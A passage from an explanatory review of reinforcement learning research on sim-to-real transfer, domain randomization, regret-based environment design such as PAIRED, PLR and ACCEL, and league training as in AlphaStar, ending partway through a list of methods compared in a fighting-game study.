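The researchers found two main errors in the simulation. The simulated motors stayed stable under commands that could make real motors oscillate, and the simulator delivered sensor readings instantly, while the policy on the real robot received them 15 to 19 milliseconds late. After they corrected both errors, a new policy learned to gallop, at 1.34 metres per second in simulation and 1.18 on the robot.

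They then tested whether randomization could have made these corrections unnecessary. They trained controllers to trot, a slower gait, in three ways: in the original simulator, in the original simulator with random pushes, and in the corrected simulator with random pushes. For each method they trained 100 controllers, took the three that did best in simulation, and ran each three times on the robot. All did well in simulation, but only those from the corrected simulator did well on the robot. Correcting only the motors or only the delay was not enough.

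He and Xu cite this as a case where dynamics randomization alone was insufficient. However, the controllers that failed had practised with random pushes, not with random masses or delays. Tan and colleagues found that the two kinds of randomization had similar effects, so the conclusion probably holds for both. Still, training with random delays of up to 40 milliseconds would have covered the real delay, so it might have fixed part of the problem.

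Randomization helped once the simulator was accurate. It worked best with policies that received four sensor readings instead of twelve. In all nine runs, these policies covered more than three metres without a fall. The policies with twelve readings had scored higher in simulation but did worse on the robot, probably because the extra readings gave them more ways to depend on details of the simulator.

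Varied training in simulation isn't always enough to prepare a robot for the real world. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes training a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, in 4,096 simulated environments at once, with random friction, mass and starting positions. Transfer to the real robot remained difficult until the developers added a neural network that imitates the real motors.

Soft materials are harder still, because a simulator can't easily represent how cloth bends and folds. He and Xu describe a robot that learned to handle cloth in a simulator with randomized visuals and dynamics. It succeeded about 90% of the time on the easiest real task, but only about 40% at folding a cloth diagonally and 47% at hanging one up. From this and three other cloth studies, they conclude that randomizing more is the least effective way to close the gap between simulation and reality. Changing what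 the robot learns, such as teaching it to fling the cloth open instead of moving it slowly, helped more.

In all these cases, the real system lies outside the training population, so the coverage bound guarantees nothing, however wide the ranges are.

### Ranges that are too wide

Training on wide ranges of robot properties can make a policy too cautious. Tan and colleagues tested controllers on simulated robots with many different properties. Those trained with randomization scored more evenly across the tests but lower on average, even though randomization is supposed to maximise the average. This is probably because each test changed one property and left the rest at normal values, while training varied all of them at once. Training therefore covered combinations of problems that the tests never included and that the real robot might never meet.

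Wide ranges may also stop a policy from learning at all. Xu and colleagues state that large randomization makes training diverge, so they widened their ranges only after the robot arm reached a set success rate. They did not test training without this delay. Akkaya and colleagues suspect that a hard enough task with wide enough ranges would be impossible to learn from scratch, but they observed only slower learning in their experiment.

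People who warn against wide randomization ranges often have in mind results like Xu and Tran's cart-pole experiment, in which a motor drives a cart back and forth to swing a hanging pendulum upright. Xu and Tran trained controllers with different amounts of randomization and tested them all in the laboratory. The only one that worked was trained with three motor properties varying by up to 5%. Controllers trained with four properties, or all of them, varying by up to 10% failed, as did those trained without randomization. The laboratory is a stable environment whose properties Xu and Tran had already measured well, so wide ranges had little to protect against.

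It is hard to tell from this experiment how much variation is too much, because the successful controller differed from the others in how many properties varied, how large the range was and how quickly it grew. One comparison also suggests that luck played a part. A controller trained with four properties varying by 10% from the first episode onward never swung the pendulum up in 100 simulated attempts, while one trained with every property varying by 10% from the first episode onward succeeded in all 100 attempts without added noise. If too much variation had caused the first failure, the second controller should have done worse.

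The two kinds of failure need opposite remedies, so a developer has to tell them apart. If the robot is too cautious, He and Xu suggest checking whether the ranges are unnecessarily wide. If it fails abruptly, they suggest comparing real and simulated movements to find what the simulator leaves out.

### Fitting the ranges to real data

Developers can also use recordings of the real robot to choose the ranges. A 2019 method called SimOpt adjusts them until simulated movements match real ones. It requires data on the real robot's movements but not its scores. Another method, BayRn, searches for the ranges that lead to the best real-world scores. Both require repeated trials on the robot during training, which may be unsafe.

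Offline domain randomization avoids this risk by using data that someone has already recorded. Each record contains a state *s*, an action *a* and the state *s′* that followed. For a simulator with properties *z*, let P(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *z*) be the probability of that outcome. Fickinger and colleagues describe the method as choosing the training distribution *p* that maximises

Σ log E[P(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *z*)] with *z* ~ *p*,

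where the sum runs over all the records. In other words, it picks the mixture of simulators that makes the recorded outcomes most likely.

Suppose the delivery robot has two simulated yards, and it stops quickly 80% of the time in the one with good grip and 30% of the time in the slippery one. If it stopped quickly in eight out of ten real attempts, the best fit would put all the weight on good grip. The simulator with good grip already predicts two slow stops in ten, so the two slow stops aren't evidence for the slippery yard. If it stopped quickly in five of the ten attempts, the best fit would be 40% good grip and 60% slippery. That mixture would fit the data even if the real yard always had a medium grip that neither simulator contains.

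Fickinger and colleagues prove that, as the amount of data grows, the fitted distribution converges to the real system's true properties, with no spread left. The proof assumes that:

- one setting of the simulator matches the real system exactly;
- the data can distinguish that setting from every other setting or mixture;
- every recorded outcome has at least some minimum probability under every distribution the method considers;
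- the recorded transitions are independent of one another, though the authors say they can relax this.

Minitaur's first simulator would have failed the first condition, because no choice of mass or friction would have corrected its motor model. Data from gentle driving on dry ground would fail the second, because it contains little information about braking on ice. The result also shows that when the method works perfectly and has unlimited data, the randomization disappears and the policy trains on a single accurate simulator. This is ideal for a machine that never changes, but it does not prepare the policy for worn motors or a new floor.

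In practice the data are limited, so some spread remains. Fickinger and colleagues report that DROPO, which fits both the average and the spread of each property, transferred better on standard benchmarks than uniform ranges or two earlier methods that use recorded data.

He and Xu recommend starting with a combination of measuring and modeling what you can, randomizing what remains uncertain, and letting the policy adapt from its recent experience. The Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, estimates its conditions from its recent movements and adapts within a fraction of a second. Digit, a humanoid robot, has walked outdoors using a transformer that adapts in a similar way and was trained only in randomized simulation. He and Xu note that researchers still need matched experiments to determine how much each part contributes.

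### Variety in real data

Some robots learn by imitating human demonstrations instead of practising in a simulator. Their training population consists of the homes, objects and camera positions in the recordings. Because demonstrations take time to collect, developers must choose between recording many in one place and recording a few in each of many places.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) compares the effects of adding training environments, objects and demonstrations. The researchers measured how far a policy fell short of a perfect score on new objects and in new environments. This shortfall, *Y*, approximately followed a power law, *Y* = *βX*^*α*, where *X* is the number of training environments, objects or pairs of the two. If *α* were −0.5, for example, four times as many environments would halve the shortfall. The researchers found no clear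 power law for the number of demonstrations when the number of environments and objects stayed fixed.

This suggests that a developer should move to a new place once a few demonstrations have covered the current one. According to He and Xu, extra demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping, and four people who prioritized variety collected enough data in one afternoon for robots to succeed about 90% of the time in new environments. The power laws are less reliable for predicting results from much larger datasets, because each fit has only six data points and the formula assumes the shortfall will keep shrinking toward zero.

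A robot running π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, cleaned for several minutes at a time in homes that were not in the model's training data. But the model had learned from a mixture of many kinds of data, so we can't tell from this result how much the variety of homes contributed.

The most useful kind of variety depends on what will change after release. He and Xu describe simulated experiments by Saxena and colleagues (2025) in which camera position and the arrangement of objects were critical. Choosing relevant demonstrations from a large existing dataset improved performance by up to 70%. J. Yang and colleagues (2026) found that broad, unstructured variety helps with changes in appearance, but that a change of robot body calls for paired examples, in which different robots make matching movements in matching scenes. Reorganising existing data into such pairs improved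 transfer between real robots by 22.5%.

Combining many datasets can create new shortcuts. Xing and colleagues (2025) found that when each dataset is narrow and very different from the others, a policy may learn to recognise which dataset a scene resembles. For example, if every recording from one laboratory shows a blue table and a robot opening drawers, the policy may try to open a drawer whenever it sees a blue table. Adding a hundred more laboratories wouldn't help if each had its own table and its own task. The proportions in which datasets are mixed also matter. ReMix, a method that learns how much weight to give each dataset, beat equal weighting of the same datasets by over 40%.

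He and Xu take these results to mean that, for the same budget, new variation relevant to the robot's eventual use helps more than repeated examples of familiar conditions. The evidence is strongest for robots that handle objects and for transfer from simulation. They treat the claim as a hypothesis for less studied machines, such as underwater vehicles and soft robots.

### How strong is the evidence?

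He and Xu also graded one main claim from each of 185 papers. Of the 43 claims about transfer from simulation to reality, 34 (79%) rested on a controlled comparison, in which the policies differed only in the method under test. Only 3 of the 43 (7%) also reported both the number of trials or training runs and a measure of how much the results varied. This omission is serious because real-world tests in the field often consist of ten or fifteen attempts.

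In the 185 papers, they found no independent group that had repeated the original comparison under similar conditions. One person did most of the grading, and the papers are not a random sample, so the percentages may not hold for robotics as a whole. The definition of replication is also strict, since it excludes tests on a new task or a different robot. Many teams have used domain randomization successfully on their own robots, which is good evidence that it can work. But those successes don't show how much of the benefit came from the randomization rather than from a better simulator, better sensors or longer training.

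## Should training environments be drawn at random or chosen to be difficult?

Choosing training environments for their difficulty can produce a more robust agent than drawing them at random. But the benefit depends on how the developer measures difficulty, and it can disappear when the random environments are rich enough.

Domain randomization ignores which environments the agent has already mastered. Automatic domain randomization, the method used to train the Rubik's cube hand, adjusts its ranges based on the agent's success but still draws mostly at random within them. Methods for "unsupervised environment design" instead choose individual environments to suit the agent's current ability. The developer specifies what can vary, such as the positions of walls, and an algorithm called the teacher picks the values.

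### Why not pick the hardest environments?

An agent learns very little from many random environments. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) used mazes made by placing an agent, a goal and some blocks on a grid. Blocks placed at random rarely line up into walls, so the agent gets little practice with corridors and dead ends. Some random mazes can't be solved because blocks surround the goal, and others only repeat what the agent already knows.

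One remedy is to train an adversary to build environments that minimize the agent's score. But in a maze, the score is lowest when the goal can't be reached, so the adversary learns to wall it off. Dennis and colleagues saw the same problem with a simulated hopping robot whose adversary could push on its joints. They raised the adversary's strength gradually over 300 rounds of training. Once the adversary reached full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

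A teacher that maximises regret has no reason to do this. Nobody can score in an impossible maze, so the agent's regret there is zero. Suppose there are three mazes, and the score is the fraction of attempts that reach the goal:

| Maze | Agent's score | Best achievable score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Learnable | 0.30 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Domain randomization gives each of the three mazes a third of the episodes. An adversary that minimises the agent's score always picks the impossible maze, while a teacher that maximises regret picks the learnable one. If practice raises the agent's score on the learnable maze to 0.98, regret there drops to 0.02, and the teacher switches to the easy maze, which now has the highest regret. The training order therefore follows the agent's progress, and nobody has to rank the mazes in advance.

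Regret is hard to estimate because the teacher rarely has access to the best achievable score. If an agent keeps failing a maze, the maze may be impossible or the agent may be weak. The main algorithms differ in how they estimate regret and where they look for environments.

### PAIRED: a second agent as the yardstick

Dennis and colleagues estimate regret by training two agents, a protagonist that the developer wants to use and an antagonist that serves as a comparison. Their algorithm, PAIRED, repeats four steps:

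1. An adversary builds a maze.
2. Both agents attempt it several times.
3. The algorithm subtracts the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score.
4. The adversary and the antagonist receive this difference as a reward, and the protagonist receives it as a penalty.

The adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents score zero. It gets less for a needlessly long maze than for a short one, because agents score more for reaching the goal quickly. The adversary therefore does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't.

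Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonist on mazes designed by a person. It solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and one called Maze in 18%. Agents trained against a score-minimising adversary solved Labyrinth in 10% of attempts and never solved Maze, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither.

This comparison put randomization at a disadvantage. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that the random mazes had a budget of 25 blocks, while PAIRED's adversary had 50. When both had 50, randomization did better than PAIRED.

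### Prioritized level replay: keep the useful random levels

Prioritized level replay (PLR) generates levels at random but chooses which ones to revisit. In the version that Jiang and colleagues studied, each episode goes one of two ways:

- The algorithm generates a random level, runs the agent on it and estimates the regret. If the estimate is high enough, the level goes into a store, replacing a low-priority level if the store is full.
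- The agent trains on a stored level. The algorithm favors levels with high estimated regret and levels it hasn't used recently, then updates the estimate.

PLR estimates regret using the agent's own prediction of its score, which many reinforcement learning methods already compute, so it needs no second agent. One estimate is the agent's best score so far on the level minus its predicted score. If the best score is 0.9 and the prediction is 0.4, the estimated regret is 0.5. Another estimate averages how far results exceed the predictions, counting any shortfall as zero.

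Jiang and colleagues also introduced robust PLR, which trains only on stored levels and uses new random levels only to measure regret. To compare the methods, they trained agents on mazes with up to 25 blocks and tested them on eight kinds of unfamiliar maze. They also ran the comparison on a car-racing game, where agents trained on generated tracks and then drove on copies of 20 Formula One circuits, which were too complex for the generator to produce. A full lap is worth 1,000 points, minus a small penalty for time.

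| Training method | Mean maze score (0 to 1) | Mean racing score |
|---|---|---|
| Score-minimising adversary | 0.0 | not tested |
| Domain randomization | 0.4 | 341 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |

PAIRED's adversary found tracks that happened to favor the antagonist, and training on them made the protagonist worse. By the end of training, the protagonist could no longer drive even the game's original, simpler tracks. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) brought PAIRED's results close to those of the replay methods, with changes that included rewarding the adversary and both agents for making less predictable choices. PAIRED's poor results were therefore probably due in part to the difficulty of training three networks at once, not only to its use of regret.

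The table compares methods after equal numbers of training steps, but the time those steps take can differ greatly between methods. In the mazes, 250 million steps took about 40 hours with randomization, 100 with PLR and 160 with PAIRED. In the racing game, randomization and PLR both took about 18 hours, so PLR's advantage there required almost no extra time.

PLR's advantage in the mazes also depended on the generator. With a 50-block budget and about 500 million steps, randomization and all the replay methods solved nearly every test maze. This made the methods hard to tell apart, so Jiang and colleagues used 25 blocks for their main comparison. The 25-block setting is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but a developer who can improve the random generator may not need a teacher.

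### ACCEL: small edits to useful levels

Random search becomes less effective as more properties vary, because useful levels become rarer. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with ACCEL, which edits levels it has already found. It starts with simple levels, such as empty rooms. After the agent trains on a stored level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to it, such as adding or removing a block, and stores the new level if its estimated regret is high. The method assumes that similar levels have similar regret.

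When agents trained on mazes of 15 by 15 squares were tested on mazes of 51 by 51, ACCEL agents succeeded 53% of the time and robust PLR agents 25%, while the other methods failed. Successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, which works in any maze whose walls are all connected. Because this is a general skill, the range of mazes covered in training doesn't explain the result on its own.

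Parker-Holder and colleagues also trained a simulated two-legged robot to cross stumps, pits, stairs and rough ground. ACCEL reached almost 75% of the best possible score, nearly three times as much as robust PLR. In another experiment, where the training levels had no stairs, ACCEL agents succeeded on stairs in only 12% of test episodes, against 2% for PLR.

Part of ACCEL's advantage came from starting with easy levels. Parker-Holder and colleagues added level editing and easy starting levels to PLR one at a time. Editing improved the results, but starting with easy levels made the bigger difference for the walking robot.

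### What the theory guarantees

The theory concerns a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither the agent nor the teacher could do better by changing only its own behavior. Dennis and colleagues prove that, if PAIRED's adversary and antagonist also coordinate perfectly, the protagonist then has a minimax-regret policy, which achieves

min over policies of [max over *z* in *Z* of regret(policy, *z*)].

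This means that no other policy has a smaller worst-case regret. Robust PLR and ACCEL have the same property at equilibrium.

In the delivery yard, the fast policy has a regret of 3 on ice, and the careful policy has a regret of 3 on dry or wet ground. Both have zero regret elsewhere. Suppose the robot can't identify the surface and has only these two policies. If it chooses between them with equal probability in each episode, its expected regret is 1.5 on every surface, and therefore in any weather. No other way of choosing gives a lower worst-case expected regret. Unlike the coverage bound, this guarantee doesn't depend on how often each surface appeared in training.

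Dennis and colleagues also prove that if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, a minimax-regret policy does too, as long as the rewards for success and failure are clearly separated. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same objective to keep agents from learning the wrong goal.

Real training falls short of these conditions. Jiang and colleagues stress that they have no proof that training reaches an equilibrium, and that the guarantee is of little use if the developer's chosen set of environments doesn't match the real ones. Training on random levels also weakens the guarantee. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a fraction *r* of training episodes use random levels, the worst-case regret can exceed the minimum by as much as 2*r*. When half the episodes are random, that margin is 1, so the guarantee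 no longer limits regret. This is why robust PLR doesn't train on new random levels.

### Do the estimates measure regret?

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested PLR's two regret estimates in JaxNav, a simulator where a robot must reach a goal using only distance readings from a laser. The researchers collected 2,500 levels for a trained PLR agent, 250 from each tenth of the range of success rates. An accurate estimate would be low on levels the agent had mastered, but the estimate based on the agent's best score rose slightly with the agent's success rate. The other estimate was so noisy that it often gave high priority to levels the agent could already solve. The researchers suspect that the agent predicts its own score badly because it sees so little of its surroundings.

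Their alternative, Sampling For Learnability, scores a level by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the agent's success rate on that level. In the three-maze example, the scores are 0.0475 for the easy maze, 0.21 for the learnable one and 0 for the impossible one. The highest possible score is 0.25, for a level the agent solves half the time. A solvable level that the agent never solves has a regret of 1 but a learnability of 0, since the agent has no successes to learn from. By default, the method tries 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 highest-scoring ones, and trains on an equal mixture of these and new random levels before searching again.

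Rutherford and colleagues then tested each agent on 10,000 random solvable levels and retested it on the ones where it did worst, so that bad luck in the first test wouldn't count against it. With one robot, all the methods had similar average success, but Sampling For Learnability did better on the worst levels. With four robots sharing the space, PLR and ACCEL failed to beat plain randomization, while Sampling For Learnability beat them all.

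Choosing levels by regret worked well when they could measure regret accurately. On levels known to be solvable, they used the agent's failure rate as a close substitute for true regret, and the resulting agent performed as well as one trained with Sampling For Learnability. The same measure did badly when they allowed unsolvable levels, because the failure rate is highest on those levels. This suggests that the problem is how regret is estimated, not the idea of choosing levels by regret.

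The worst-case test uses the same level generator as training, so it finds rare failures within *p* and doesn't test a shift to *q*. The evidence for better transfer is more mixed. The new method also did best on a set of hand-designed levels for the single robot, but on hand-designed mazes most methods performed about equally. The method applies only where each attempt either succeeds or fails.

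Difficulty may not be the only useful criterion. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) reports a test on the same 20 Formula One circuits, in which choosing training tracks by novelty alone beat robust PLR by a significant margin and combining novelty with regret did best. At least on these circuits, variety among the training tracks seems to matter more than their estimated regret.

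### Regret that training can't remove

Even a teacher that measures regret perfectly can choose unhelpful environments if the agent lacks information it needs. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) gives the example of a corridor that ends in a fork, with the goal hidden on one side. The agent scores 1 if it turns towards the goal and −1 if it doesn't. Guessing scores 0 on average and the best possible score is 1, so the regret stays at 1 however long the agent trains. Ordinary mazes in the example have a regret of at most 0.9. A teacher that maximises regret therefore keeps choosing the fork, and the agent stops learning to solve mazes.

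Beukman and colleagues confirmed this by giving robust PLR the exact regret. The method trained almost entirely on forks and did poorly on ordinary mazes. In another experiment, the teacher could choose between walking tasks and a guessing game with large rewards. It mostly chose the guessing game, and a simulated four-legged "ant" trained this way scored −50 at walking.

The paper's solution, ReMiDi, first trains on the levels with the highest regret. It then sets aside those levels and any that the agent can't tell apart from them, and trains on the rest while trying to preserve what the agent has learned. The ant scored 257 with ReMiDi. The method requires knowing which levels look the same to the agent, and that may be impractical outside simple simulators.

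Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to cause this failure, and they say it hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that crude estimates of regret are less prone to it, so better estimates could make it more common. Switching to learnability wouldn't necessarily help. An agent that guesses at random at the fork succeeds half the time, which gives the fork the highest possible learnability score.

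### Choosing the environment and the opponent together

In a competitive game, the difficulty of an environment depends on the opponent. An open arena may be dangerous against an opponent that attacks head-on, while winding corridors may suit one that defends. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, show with a small example why a teacher should choose the two together. The table gives the agent's regret for each pairing:

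| Opponent | Arena 1 | Arena 2 | Arena 3 | Arena 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

Arena 3 has the highest average regret of any arena, and opponent C has the highest of any opponent. A teacher that chooses the arena and the opponent separately therefore pairs arena 3 with opponent C, which has a regret of 0.4, and misses the pairing of arena 1 with opponent A, which has a regret of 0.6.

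MAESTRO trains the agent against frozen copies of itself from earlier in training. Each copy has its own store of high-regret environments. The algorithm is most likely to choose the opponent whose store contains the highest regret, but it has a small chance of choosing any of the others. It usually trains the agent on an environment from that opponent's store, and otherwise tests a new random one. The opponents are frozen because in ordinary self-play the opponent changes as the agent learns, so stored regret estimates soon go out of date.

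Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO's agents in a laser-tag game and a two-car racing game, against unfamiliar opponents on human-designed arenas and tracks. The agents were more robust than those trained with the other methods tested. Although they had trained only on randomly generated environments, they even beat specialists that had trained directly on the test environment.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) tests whether the environment and opponent need to be chosen together by measuring the agent's regret against each past opponent in 16 random environments per game. As in the small example, choosing them separately could miss the pairing with the highest regret. This supports joint selection, but it doesn't measure how much of MAESTRO's advantage came from joint selection and how much from its varied pool of opponents.

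## Does a league of opponents produce an agent that is hard to exploit?

League training usually produces a stronger agent than plain self-play, and the agent is less likely to forget how to beat old opponents. There is much less evidence that the agent is hard to exploit. When a researcher tested this directly in the fighting game Street Fighter, newly trained opponents beat league-trained agents about 94% of the time.

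MAESTRO's frozen opponents were all earlier copies of the agent. A league can also include agents trained only to find weaknesses. Both kinds of opponent were introduced to address a problem with self-play.

### Why self-play can go round in circles

Suppose an agent learning rock-paper-scissors by self-play starts with rock. Training moves it to paper, which beats rock, then to scissors, which beats paper, and then back to rock. Each version beats the one before, so the results look like steady progress. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post about its agent for the video game StarCraft II, links such cycles to forgetting, in which an agent may keep improving against its latest version while losing the ability to beat older ones.

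Fictitious play avoids the cycle by training against the average of all past strategies. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), in *DiffFP*, give the update. If the average already contains *k* strategies, then

new average = *k*/(*k* + 1) × old average + 1/(*k* + 1) × best response to the opponent's average.

The table shows this rule applied to rock-paper-scissors. Both players use the same strategy and switch to a new move whenever two replies are equally good.

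| Round | Move added | Rock, paper and scissors so far | Best response's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Scissors | 1, 2, 1 | 1/4 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 |
| 9 | Rock | 4, 2, 3 | 1/9 |

The moves still rotate, but each new one changes the average less. After 100 rounds, a perfect opponent gains 0.01 per game against the mixture. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average approaches a Nash equilibrium if the best responses are accurate enough, and no opponent can exploit that equilibrium.

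Only the mixture of strategies has this protection. The newest strategy is a single move, and an opponent who knows that move can beat it every time. A developer who trains by fictitious play and then releases only the latest agent may lose the protection. To keep it, the developer can pick a past agent at random for each game or train one network to imitate their average strategy.

### Policy-space response oracles

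Fictitious play keeps giving weight to early, weak strategies. A method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO) chooses the weights by solving a small game between the policies found so far:

1. Start with one policy, or a few.
2. Play every policy against every other and record the average results in a table, the payoff matrix.
3. Compute the equilibrium mixture for that table, meaning the probabilities that leave no policy in it with anything to gain.
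4. Train a new policy as a best response to the mixture.
5. Add the new policy and repeat, until a new policy can't beat the mixture.

In rock-paper-scissors, the full payoff matrix from the row player's side is:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If PSRO starts with rock alone, the mixture is all rock and the best response is paper. With rock and paper in the table, the equilibrium is all paper, because paper never does worse than rock. The best response is now scissors. With all three in the table, the equilibrium plays each a third of the time. No strategy beats it, so the method stops.

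In a large game, step 4 uses reinforcement learning, which finds only an approximate best response, so the method may stop too early. Karthikeyan and Pant point out that a limited training budget also fills the population with under-trained policies.

### How AlphaStar's league worked

StarCraft II is a war game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, each seeing only part of the map. Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained networks to imitate humans in 971,000 recorded games. They then trained 12 agents in a league for 44 days, regularly adding frozen copies of the agents to the league, which ended with almost 900 players.

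The 12 agents were of three types:

| Type | Number | Opponents | After adding a copy to the league |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players; 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Always continues |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or earlier versions if those are too strong | Restarts from the network that imitates humans |
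| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | Restarts from that network 25% of the time |

Only the main agents were meant to play against people. A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the main agents, and a league exploiter looks for strategies that no player in the league can beat. An exploiter can be useful without being good in general. For example, a surprise early attack is good practice for a main agent that can't stop it, even if other players could.

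Playing all past opponents equally often would waste many games on those the agent almost always beats. Vinyals and colleagues instead made the chance of choosing an opponent proportional to a function of *x*, the agent's win rate against that opponent. They used two functions, (1 − *x*) raised to some power and *x*(1 − *x*). With a power of 2 and three opponents, the chances would be:

| Opponent | Agent's win rate | Equal chances | (1 − *x*)² | *x*(1 − *x*) |
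|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.95 | 33% | 0.2% | 12% |
| Even | 0.50 | 33% | 24% | 65% |
| Strong | 0.10 | 33% | 76% | 23% |

Main agents normally used the first function. It shifts training from average performance toward worst-case performance, because an agent can't offset losses to one rare strategy by beating everyone else more often. Main exploiters and struggling main agents used the second, which favors evenly matched opponents. Sampling For Learnability later used the same formula to choose levels.

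### What each part of the league contributed

Vinyals and colleagues measured the contributions in smaller experiments, with one map and only Protoss players. They rated agents against a fixed set of test agents using Elo, a score computed from wins and losses. They also recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents, without exploiters | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
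|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritized | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half prioritized | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play learned quickly but forgot more. Mixing in past opponents prevented most of the forgetting without lowering Elo. Elo alone would not have revealed the forgetting, since the last two rows differ by only 21 points.

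Adding main exploiters to the half-and-half mixture raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The whole league's performance against another league, with each playing its best mixture of agents, rose from 6% to 35% and then 62%. This is good evidence that exploiters help, but the test agents included 20 league exploiters from a full league run, so the test favored agents that had practised against that kind of opponent.

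Human data made an even bigger difference. An agent trained without it had an Elo of 149, compared with 1,540 for an agent that started from human games, stayed close to human play and practised human strategies. Much of the league's variety therefore came from human players.

The exploiters also need a lot of computing power. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to train a similar league with less. Giving exploiters as many training steps as AlphaStar's would have taken more than ten days per round and left the league with too few members. With fewer steps, the exploiters fell further behind the main agent as training went on.

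### Did people find weaknesses in AlphaStar?

AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's public servers, with limits on how fast it could act and how much of the map it could see at once. The final version won 25 of 30 games as Protoss, 18 of 30 as Terran and 18 of 30 as Zerg. Its ratings put it above 99.8% of ranked players.

These games tested AlphaStar's strength against people who didn't know what they were facing. Vinyals and colleagues say the games do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is when someone plays it repeatedly. In late 2018, an earlier version with looser limits won all ten games against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. A prototype with a restricted camera then lost a game to Komincz. In DeepMind's post, Komincz says of the final system, "I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

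AlphaStar's training provides some indirect evidence of robustness. Its main exploiters did worse as training went on, and its main agents improved against 17 held-out agents, each trained to follow a particular human strategy. But the exploiters might also have done worse because they were bad at searching for weaknesses. The later paper *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters trained to pursue specific goals are much better at spotting weaknesses than AlphaStar's.

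### Why games may need the most variety at middling skill

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, offer an explanation of why populations help. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height is skill and width is how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything, and narrow at the tip because few are nearly perfect. It is widest at fairly low to middling skill, where many styles of play each have their own strengths and weaknesses.

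"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that many games contain enormous cycles. In the proof, each strategy has a number and signals it through its opening moves, while either side can still win. A prearranged table then determines which strategy wins, so any pattern of wins and losses is possible. Tic-tac-toe has room for any such pattern among 47 strategies, and Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. These strategies are very weak, and people are unlikely to play them.

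"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" studies training in a simplified model that sorts strategies into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer. Training keeps a pool of fixed size and repeatedly replaces one member with a new strategy that beats the entire pool. The paper proves that this makes progress if the pool has at least as many members as there are strategies in the lowest layer that any member occupies.

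For example, a game might have rock, paper and scissors at one skill level and a master strategy above them that beats all three. With only one opponent in the pool, training can cycle through rock, paper and scissors indefinitely. With all three in the pool, only the master strategy beats every opponent, so training to beat the whole pool must lead to it. Skill levels with many strategies that beat one another in cycles need large pools, while a smaller pool is enough near the highest skill level, where there are fewer such strategies.

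AlphaStar's results fit this picture. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles among its Protoss players that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 that involved main agents alone. Czarnecki and colleagues also report the spinning-top shape in nine real games.

But the layered model assumes that a strong agent never loses to a strategy from a lower layer, and a developer worried about exploitation needs to know whether that is true. The assumption can fail for trained agents, as adversaries trained against finished Go systems have shown. Even if the best strategies rarely form cycles, as a narrow tip implies, a network near the tip may still have weaknesses that an adversary can exploit.

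### Training a new opponent against the finished agent

Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton thesis, reports a direct test of exploitability using FightLadder, a platform for training agents on fighting games such as Street Fighter. It compares league training with five other methods:

- PPO, which trains one agent without a learning opponent.
- IPPO, in which two agents train against each other's current version.
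- Two-timescale learning, which is similar but has one agent learn much more slowly.
- Fictitious self-play, which applies fictitious play to neural networks.
- PSRO.

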